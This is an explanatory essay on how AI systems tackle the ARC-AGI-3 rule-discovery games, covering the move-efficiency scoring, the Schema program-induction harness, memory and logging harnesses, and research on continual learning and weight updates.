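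There is some evidence that the methods behind small systems are general, even if each trained network is not. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model handled Sudoku and mazes in addition to ARC, and Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to recover known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements. But in each case people chose the representation and prepared the training examples or the building blocks. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise chose to treat the puzzles as images, which was part of solving them, and trained their networks on hundreds of thousands of generated examples. A single network of 18 million weights scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and two networks together, with about 73 million weights, scored 60.4%.

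An LLM's designers make far fewer choices of this kind for any one task, because they use the same text-trained network for all of them. To match that, a system without a language model would have to choose its own representation for an unfamiliar kind of problem, and none of the puzzle-solvers discussed here does. Case and Danger don't want AI to return to purely symbolic methods, and one of their design sketches combines an LLM with AlexNot and a growing library like DreamCoder's.

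## What does a system need when it must discover the rules by acting?

Unlike the static puzzles, the games of ARC-AGI-3 come with no demonstrations, so a system has to learn by playing what its controls do and what counts as winning. Every leading language model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, but some now need fewer moves than most people who finish the same levels. Experiments suggest that a system does much better when it writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions and uses the program to plan. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from reading the screen.

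### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game offers up to seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The game changes only in response to moves, so fast reflexes don't help. A language model's prompt explains that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply, but not what counts as winning.

Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of ls20, a game in which the player carries a symbol that works like a key. On level 2 the player must rotate the symbol and reach the goal before running out of energy, refuelling at stations that work only once. Level 3 has a marker that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5 the marker that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time the contact.

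The games rely on the same core knowledge as the older puzzles, along with simple physics, and avoid conventions like green for "go". *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a check that each game was new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. To rule out luck, the designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they made exceptions for the easy opening levels. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

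Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different rules, and ARC Prize keeps them private for testing.

### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC Prize's measure is relative human action efficiency (RHAE), which compares a system's moves with those of people playing for the first time. For each level:

level score = (moves in the human baseline / moves the system made)²

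If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous to a system that tries things blindly. Reasoning and running code don't count as moves. ARC Prize stops a system at five times the baseline, so a level completed within the limit scores at least 4%.

A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.) Each level's weight equals its number. A system that scores 25% on level 1 of a five-level game, 100% on level 2 and 115% on level 3, then fails the last two, gets (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.15)/15, or 38%, for the game. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%, so great efficiency on early levels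 can't make up for failing later ones.

Descriptions of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

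The current baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. It leaves out everyone who got stuck, so an average member of the public would score well below 100%. ARC Prize published 342 human attempts at the public games, and the player finished every level in only 145 of them (42%). Two of the 12 people who tried the game sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level is based on two players. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

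### From below 1% to 81%

ARC Prize compares companies' models in its standard harness, which keeps only a model's own notes from move to move. The table lists the best score on private games at each date.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score in the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models | below 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
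| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March scores imply that the models seldom completed even the first level at human pace, which would earn 4.8% on a six-level game and 1.8% on a ten-level game.

The score nearly quadrupled in the fifteen days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. The model translated games into algebra and worked out the equations for reflections by itself. ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning.

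The December figure comes from Faisal, who ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, at 70.3%. The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after each move, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to settings like this one.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098, or about $475 a game. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. In the standard harness, Astra's best run used the highest reasoning setting and was also its cheapest. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and cost almost twice as much, probably because it used more moves.

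In a harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model "understands" the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, while brute-force methods still waste moves. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

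The comparison somewhat favors Astra, which could think for any length of time before each move without lowering its score. The human players had a 90-minute session and earned a bonus for each game they finished, so they had a reason to hurry but no reason to save moves. Still, Astra could not have beaten the baseline by trying things at random, so the result is good evidence that it learned the rules from few observations.

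### How earlier models misread the games

If efficient play mostly follows from understanding the rules, the runs in which models failed to understand them are worth studying. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so they used separate runs in which they prompted it to describe its thinking.

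Most often, a model correctly saw what a control did but never worked out how it helped solve the task. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and scored 0%.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. They assumed from a slight resemblance that the whole game worked the same way, and wasted moves testing that assumption. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20 as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Chollet predicted this behaviour when he said that language models fetch a stored template, though here the model had trouble dropping its template even with evidence that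 it was failing.

Winning a level did not always mean that the model had the rules right. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, and the model kept building on the same assumption and never recovered. A program fails in a similar way on a static puzzle when it fits the demonstrations but not the test.

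The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and followed it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea, then moved on to others. In ar25, where shapes have mirror images, it described the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Requiring the model to state its theory exactly, and checking that theory after every move, might prevent either failure.

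### A theory that can be run

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that does this. The language model writes down its theory of the game as a program, an executable world model, and the harness tests the program against the game. They call the method interactive program induction, and it has four parts:

1. **Write.** One part of the program turns the coloured grid into a list of objects and their properties, along with anything worth remembering from earlier moves. Another part states what each action does to them. Given the current screen and an action, the program predicts the next screen.
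2. **Check.** The harness replays every move made so far through the program and reports each case where the prediction was wrong. The model revises the program and checks it again against the whole history, so that fixing one rule doesn't quietly break another.
3. **Plan.** Feeding the program's predictions back into it simulates a sequence of moves without touching the game. The model sets a target, and an ordinary search looks for moves that reach it in the simulation. The target may be the end of the level, or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
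4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it drops the rest of the plan and returns the surprise to the model. While the predictions hold, it doesn't need to call the model at all.

In ls20, for example, the program might predict that the symbol stays orange when the player moves onto an unfamiliar marker. If the symbol turns blue instead, the harness stops and the model adds a rule that this marker changes the symbol's colour.

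The program saves moves because it can search a simulation without making moves in the game. Suppose a level has 200 reachable squares, and the symbol can have four orientations and four colours. That makes 3,200 possible situations, which a computer can search in well under a second. Exploring them in the game could take thousands of moves.

The method extends the program search used on static puzzles, where a system tests candidate programs on three or four demonstrations. In a game, every move produces another example, and the system can choose the most informative moves. Plain English rules like Berman's were workable when a model had to apply them to a few small grids, but a game can produce hundreds of observations. Checking rules against all of them by hand is much harder, while a computer can rerun a program on them without mistakes.

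Zeng and colleagues ran four model configurations on the 25 public games. They compared Schema with the model developers' own coding harnesses, in which a model can already keep notes and run code.

| Model | Developer's coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 62.3% | 96.7% |
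| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With ARC-AGI-3's basic harness, which has no tools, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Claude Fable 5 finished all 25 games with Schema and 14 with the coding harness. With Schema, it used 57% as many moves as the human baseline across all 183 levels. The model was the same each time, so it must already have been able to work out most of the games, and the harness determined whether it did.

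These scores are on public games, and ARC Prize does not count them as a measure of progress. The public games are easier, and anyone designing a harness can study them. ARC Prize found that a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, while on another the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A high score in Schema could partly reflect choices that happen to suit these 25 games.

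Schema's results on other tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules. In one, the player asks whether chosen strings of characters obey a rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. At medium reasoning, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives in a basic harness, compared with 19 games and 34 lives with Schema. At maximum reasoning the gain was smaller, from 19 games to all 21. On MazeBench, which takes tens of thousands of moves, Astra with Schema matched the median of the top 50 human players.

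Schema also cost about 15% less than the basic harness for each DiG-bench level completed ($3.40 against $4.00). It spent more on early levels and less on levels 9 to 14, as one would expect if writing a program takes extra work at first but saves work when later levels reuse the same rules. Engineers may not need to impose this structure, because GPT-6 Astra wrote game models and a script for checking its predictions when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code.

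### Removing one part at a time

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games where people needed the most moves, with a limit of 2,000 moves per game.

| Version of Schema | RHAE on the ten hardest games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
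| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Each removal lowered the average score by at least 10 points. With only ten games, one game can shift the average by up to about 10 points, so the order of the three middle results means little. The largest drop, 20.5 points, came from letting plans continue after a wrong prediction. That version still had its program but scored lower than the one with only prose, probably because following a long plan based on a wrong program wastes more moves than playing cautiously without one. Without the stopping rule, 58% of all moves came after a prediction had already failed. On the second level of ls20, the model planned as if the refuelling stations were reusable, played 42 more moves after the first sign that this was wrong, and ran out of energy at an empty station.

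The replays also show how a program helps. In cn04 the player moves and rotates pieces so that their connectors meet without the pieces overlapping, and on the fifth level one of the pieces grows. When the model kept its theory in prose, it kept returning to the question of how connectors work and took 1,219 moves. With a program, it listed the possible arrangements, ruled out those that broke the geometric constraints, and finished in 279 moves.

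Checking also guards against a subtler mistake, in which a system loses rules it had already found while revising its program. In ar25, the version without checks changed its program to identify the piece it was moving. This improved predictions on the current level, but the share of all past moves that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%, and nothing in the system detected the loss. The complete system ended with a program that reproduced 99.6% of its history.

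### Is the difficulty in reading the screen?

The models may also have scored low because they couldn't see the board properly, as Patel suggested about the static puzzles. Chollet's answer, that the grids are small, is weaker here because an ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, more than four times as many as the largest static grid. When the screen is written as a list of numbers, cells that touch vertically end up far apart in the text.

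Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that this matters more than planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. People need about 10 moves to finish that level.

- With the screen as raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves, kept running into walls and failed.
- With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves.
- With a picture and a description of the terrain and gauges, it took 12.
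- When it could also write and run code, it took 6.

Banwait attributes over 90% of the gain to presenting the screen better. That is fair if one counts moves, but the squared score gives more weight to the later improvements. Finishing in 24 moves would score about 17%, in 12 about 69%, and in 6 the maximum of 115%. The experiment was also a single run on one easy level.

In a harder test, Banwait added a written briefing to the screenshots of a later ls20 level, and the model went from using up all its moves to finishing in 6. But the briefing explained what each object did and how the rules worked, which the player is supposed to discover, so the test can't show whether it helped the model see the board or understand it.

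Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, uses ordinary code to find the objects on the screen and compute facts such as which squares a player can reach and which shapes are mirror images. It gives the model these results as certain, and each object's role as a guess with a single move that would test it. On 23 games not used to develop the code, it reconstructed every grid correctly, but its guesses about roles from a single screen were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Accurate perception is therefore only part of what a system needs, because a player can't tell from one screen which shape it controls or what it has to do.

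The estimated benefit of perception is smaller in the full system. Sarbloh scored 59.4% on the public games without its briefing and 63.5% with it. It scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games, where it had one graphics card, nine hours in total and no internet access. An earlier prize-winner in the same contest scored 1.21%, and Tufa Labs later won with 72.56%.

The ARC Prize Foundation rejects the perception account. It argues that the format can't have held Claude Opus 4.6 back, because the model reached 97.1% with the Duke harness through the same interface. That argument is incomplete, because a harness may do some of the perception for the model. The replays are a better reason to doubt the perception account, since models often reported correctly what a key had changed and then drew the wrong conclusion. Scores in the standard harness have also risen above 80% without any added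 code for reading the screen. Still, perception may well have been a serious obstacle for weaker models, including the one Banwait tested, and Schema's programs also have to turn the grid into objects before they can predict anything.

Planning matters too, even in the game that Banwait used. On the fifth level of ls20, where the rotation marker moves, Schema without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves it had seen. The model planned its route without running a search and took 233 moves. The complete system, with search, took 65, which is worth nearly thirteen times as much under the squared score.

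## What does explicit memory add?

Schema can check a program against every earlier move only because its harness keeps all the moves. A language model keeps nothing between calls except the text the software sends back to it, so somebody has to decide what that text contains. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, this decision has changed one model's score by as much as 80 points. Memory that lasts across tasks is much less advanced, and people disagree about whether fluid intelligence requires it.

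### Where a system can keep what it has learned

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Recent text, word for word | Fills up |
| Retained reasoning | The hidden thoughts behind earlier moves | Takes up space in the context |
| Compaction | A summary that replaces older text | May omit a detail that matters later |
| Notes | Whatever the model chooses to write down | The model must guess what will matter |
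| Searchable record | Every observation and action, in a file | The model must know what to look for |
| Lasting weight changes | The effects of training on new material | Can damage older knowledge |

The games fill a context window quickly. A screen has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models use about one token for each. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's standard harness deletes the oldest messages once a conversation passes 175,000 characters, which leaves room for about 42 screens. A window of a million tokens would hold about 240 screens. Models also tend to use their context less well as it fills up, which engineers call context rot.

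Hidden reasoning disappears even sooner if the harness doesn't keep it. Suppose a model works out on move 10 that a certain marker rotates the symbol it carries. If the harness discards that reasoning and the model hasn't written the rule in a note, on move 11 the model has only the earlier moves and screens, and must work out the rule again.

Compaction can replace two screens that show a marker turning the symbol blue (about 8,200 tokens) with a sentence that states the rule (about ten tokens). This works very well as long as nothing else on those screens turns out to matter. A harness that records everything avoids the risk of losing something important, but the model then has to find the right entry in a file far too long to read.

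### The same model with more memory

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. In the standard harness, the model scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning between moves and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to reinterpret the game at every move. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes. It estimates from ARC Prize's published logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

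The claim that the score tripled holds for the public games. The 7.8% on the official leaderboard comes from the private games, which are harder. Some press reports mixed the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the private games in the standard harness.

ARC Prize ran a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-6 Astra on the private games at every reasoning setting in two setups. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

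| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best runs in each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. When the setting is the same in both harnesses, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The reasoning setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points.

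In the bottom row, where reasoning was switched off, the adapter still added 61.5 points, even though there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from how the adapter handled the history of the game. Oddly, Astra did worse on the standard harness with a little reasoning than with none, possibly because a model without a hidden channel has to put its working in visible text, which the harness can keep.

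The extra memory also saved time and money. ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

The newer models show the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with its provider's adapter, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, and ARC Prize lists its best result as 97.7%, without naming the harness. The three models are 31 points apart in the standard harness and less than 3 points apart on their best results. Part of the gap closes because scores can't exceed 100%. But the ranking of the leading models in the standard harness also seems to depend largely on how well they write notes to themselves now.

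ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information and lets the model decide what to keep. One can object that no human tester had to forget their own thoughts after every move. The Decoder reports that Chollet responded by allowing general settings that every customer can use and ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

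### A record that the model can search

All these adapters belong to the companies that make the models, but a team at Duke University built a memory that works with any model that can write code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that logs every action and the resulting screen in a file. The model can't load the whole file, which can reach 320,000 lines, so it writes short programs to search it. A program might find each move where the score changed, or replay all the moves through the model's own simulation of the game and list the wrong predictions. The work won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize's paper competition.

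Fox and colleagues compared the same coding agent with and without the log. GPT-5.5 played the 25 public games, with up to 500 actions per game. The table gives averages over several runs. In half of the tests, the harness deleted the agent's own files, including its notes, after every call.

| | Agent's files kept | Agent's files wiped |
|---|---|---|
| With the log | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| Without the log | 24.0% | 19.9% |

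The log raised the score by 17 to 21 points. The agent's own files added about 4 points without the log and almost none with it. But the log helped only if the agent could search it or run code. An agent that could only open the log scored 23.1%, no better than an agent with no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%.

The gains were largest in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs and the agent without it averaged 34.2%. In sb26 and cd82, where the board shows most of what matters, both agents did well. When Fox and colleagues cut the context window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log did no worse, but the other agent's performance steadily declined.

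With Claude Fable 5, this simple design scored 82.1%, close to Schema's 84.4%, counting the better of two attempts for each, and it used less than a quarter as many tokens. Fox and colleagues' agent often wrote a simulation of the game, although, unlike Schema's agent, it was not asked to.

Larger gains exist, but they can't be credited to memory alone. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues at NVIDIA, in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games, but their harness also let the model simulate each game in code and gave it a 50-line file of instructions. A complete record isn't always necessary. ARC Prize describes a system from Tufa Labs, a winner of the contest's first milestone prize, that keeps only its instructions and the recent history. The team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see pictures. It ran a model of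 27 billion weights on the contest's limited hardware, where a long context is hard to support.

### What happens to notes over time

Fox and colleagues' design leaves behind files that let researchers see what an agent does with its knowledge when the rules change. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) followed seven runs of such an agent through 689 level changes.

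The agent never reused 74% of the 2,319 scripts it wrote before a change of level, even in modified form. When it did carry knowledge forward, it usually rewrote the script, keeping the general rules and replacing the details of the old level. In the game su15, for example, the simulator for level 6 kept five functions from level 5 unchanged and replaced four, including those for the layout and the winning condition. DreamCoder, by contrast, keeps a growing library.

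The agent handled its notes differently, adding to them but never deleting anything. In wa30 it first wrote, correctly, that the player's character occupied two cells. Later it added a "correction" to one cell, and 80 moves after that it went back to two. All three claims stayed in the file, none marked as withdrawn. This did little harm because the agent could check the log. An earlier agent, which kept its memory in prose, had no such protection. While condensing that memory from 2,416 entries to 106, it filed a guess about a limit on moves under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and relied on it from then on.

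The worst errors came from beliefs that had once been true. In m0r0, the horizontal controls reverse after level 4 and again after level 5. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 assumed the old direction on level 5 and failed at first. In one run, it corrected the value in its program, kept that value for level 6, and was wrong again. In the other two, it rewrote its program so that the direction was a setting to fill in for each level, and it found the right direction on level 6 within a few moves. Its notes in those two runs still recorded each level's direction as a fact.

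Memory also can't make up for a weak model. In this design Claude Opus 5 scored between 97% and 100% on the public games, while Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored between 7% and 8%. The runs also differed in their prompts and limits, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

### Does fluid intelligence need learning that lasts?

Except for lasting changes to the weights, these memories are usually discarded after one game. Patel, who defended scaling in his 2024 conversation with Chollet, argued in his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* that this failure to retain what was learned is the main obstacle between LLMs and AGI. He grants that a model may start out better at a task than an average person, but argues that the person improves over months by noticing small failures and adjusting, while the model starts each session where it started the last one.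 The missing ability is called continual learning, which means learning from a series of tasks without losing what was learned before.

Patel compares a model that relies on written notes to a saxophone class in which each student plays until the first mistake and is sent home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play the piece without practicing. Patel argues that this would fail however often the instructions were rewritten, because much of the skill can't be put into words. He therefore expects compaction to work less well outside software engineering, since less of the knowledge in other fields is already in text. Sutton similarly complains that a released model no longer changes when something unexpected happens.

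Wu, Passenger and Song take the opposite view. They argue that an agent with frozen weights faces the same continual learning problem and can solve it using what it keeps in files. If the agent discards a belief by mistake, the evidence for it stays in the log, so the agent has to do some extra work but doesn't lose an ability.

Some evidence suggests that notes can help a model a lot when the knowledge in them is easy to state. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a post by a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.3% on the public games alone and 96.4% with manuals that GPT-5.6 had written after playing the same games, while using a third as many tokens. That is encouraging for Patel's second student, but a game's rules are far easier to write down than the feel of playing a saxophone. The gain is also in crystallized ability, since the small model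 was applying rules that another model had discovered.

Fox and colleagues tested whether a log helps over repeated attempts at NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five games in a row, and the score was an estimate of how often human players who get that far go on to win. The log helped modestly in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. All five games used the same random seed, so some of the gain may have come from remembering that particular dungeon rather than from getting better at the game.

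A broader test gives a less flattering picture. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built series of tasks in six fields, among them sales forecasting, software and poker. In one, a system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names, and earns more when it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the names and formats change, and some of its knowledge becomes false. To separate learning from ability, they run each system with and without memory of the earlier tasks:

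gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose a system can make 15 queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. If it uses 12 queries without memory and 6 with it, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The maximum score is 1, so it gains 0.4 of a possible 0.8, or 50%. The best real system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation kept in its context, gained 25.4% on average across the six fields. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad instead.

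Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than purpose-built memory, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full conversation and only 7.8% with a notepad, but it gained 20.2% with Mem0, a system that extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant ones. Models often held on to an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed that it was wrong. The 25.4% is hard to interpret because the maximum may be higher than any learner could reach. No system found the hidden pattern in the epidemiology task.

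These results show that learning over many tasks is still weak, but whether that amounts to weak fluid intelligence depends on the definition. Cattell thought that people use fluid ability to build crystallized ability, and a system that forgets everything at the end of each task can use fluid ability without ever accumulating crystallized ability. The patient H.M. was in a similar position after brain surgery in 1953, when he lost most of his ability to form new long-term memories. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that he then had an IQ of 112, a little higher than before the surgery. IQ tests include some crystallized items, but a man without working fluid intelligence would not have done so well.

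Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Definition of AGI*, which scores AI models on ten abilities worth 10 points each. The abilities come from a theory of human intelligence that grew out of Cattell and Horn's work.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
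| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

Between the two models, the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 points, while the score for storing new memories stayed at 0. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as a workaround that hides this memory gap. The scores support Patel's claim that continual learning is missing, but count against the stronger claim that fluid intelligence can't develop without it.

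The stronger claim is partly right for problems that take weeks. H.M. could solve a puzzle he could keep in mind, but not one that required him to build on a discovery from days earlier. An agent with a complete log is better off than he was, if it can find what it needs.

### Writing new knowledge into the weights

If much of what a worker learns can't go into notes, the obvious place to store it is the weights. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned earlier. A model with two weights, y = a × x₁ + b × x₂, shows why this happens.

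Suppose a model computes ax + by for an input (x, y), and has learned that (1, 0) should give 3, with a = 3 and b = 0. A new example requires 5 for the input (1, 1), where the model gives 3. Both weights contributed to the error, so a step of gradient descent raises both, to a = 4 and b = 1. The new example is now right, but the old one gives 4 instead of 3. Raising only b, to 2, would have made both answers right. In a large network, most weights contribute to many facts and skills, so each update disturbs some of them.

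*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the second solution. Its network has a large table of memory slots, and training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. After training on new facts, the model's score on a set of older questions fell by 89% with ordinary training, 71% with LoRA, the method that contest teams use to retrain on a single puzzle, and 11% with the sparse updates. The model learned the new facts as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods. This is a large improvement for facts, but the saxophone example is a harder case.

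Another approach builds a trainable memory into the network itself. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024), from Google, adds a small network whose weights go on changing while the model reads. It learns to associate each incoming piece of text with the context in which it appeared:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + update

update = η × previous update − θ × gradient

The gradient is large when the memory predicted the new piece badly, so surprising material changes the memory more than routine material does. The η term carries some of the surprise over to the text that follows, and α makes old memories fade. The model sets all three quantities for each token. Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens and found facts hidden in them more accurately than the models it was compared with.

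*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary next-token training for the same purpose, updating part of the model on the text it is reading. A 3-billion-weight model used longer contexts as well as a standard transformer did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens because it didn't have to reread everything. Both designs mainly extend the context window, and their tests measure how well a model recalls or predicts a long text rather than whether it can discover an unfamiliar rule.

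*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Titans that addresses forgetting more directly by updating different parts of the network at different speeds. The fast parts can learn the current task while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. Asawa and colleagues have invited others to add systems that update their weights but tested none themselves, so their benchmark can't yet show whether such a system would learn more from 40 database questions than a model that just keeps the conversation in its context.

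## Do the extra parts have to be built from outside?

Engineers wrote Schema's checking loop and the searchable log in *PRO-LONG* before any model played a game with them. Some researchers think language models will always need such parts from outside. Others expect a capable enough model to build them itself or do without them. In tests run in 2026, the strongest models built a lot for themselves, but most models did not reliably improve what they had built.

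### A model that proposes and checkers that decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue for outside parts. They start from the limit on what a model can compute before its next token. But some yes-or-no questions, such as whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, can take arbitrarily long to settle.

They also doubted that a model could check its own work. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour, and found it no better at judging colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

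Their framework therefore separates proposing from checking:

1. The LLM proposes a plan.
2. Critics examine it. A "hard" critic is a program that tests correctness. For planning problems this can be VAL, a validation program that steps through the plan using a formal description of what each action requires and changes. If the plan lifts a block that has another block on top, VAL reports the error. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and an LLM can play that part.
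3. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may say only "try again" or may list every error.
4. The LLM proposes another plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts one.

A weak model may fail to produce a plan that gets through, but any plan that does is correct according to the formal description. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 70% of delivery problems, but only about 10% of Blocksworld problems with disguised names.

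GPT-4 solved about 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems in one attempt when the prompt included an example. If every problem had that chance on every attempt, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of them, by the formula for repeated attempts. The loop fell well short of that despite its feedback, so the model must have had almost no chance of solving some problems. A checker can reject bad plans for those problems, but it can't supply a good plan if the model never generates one.

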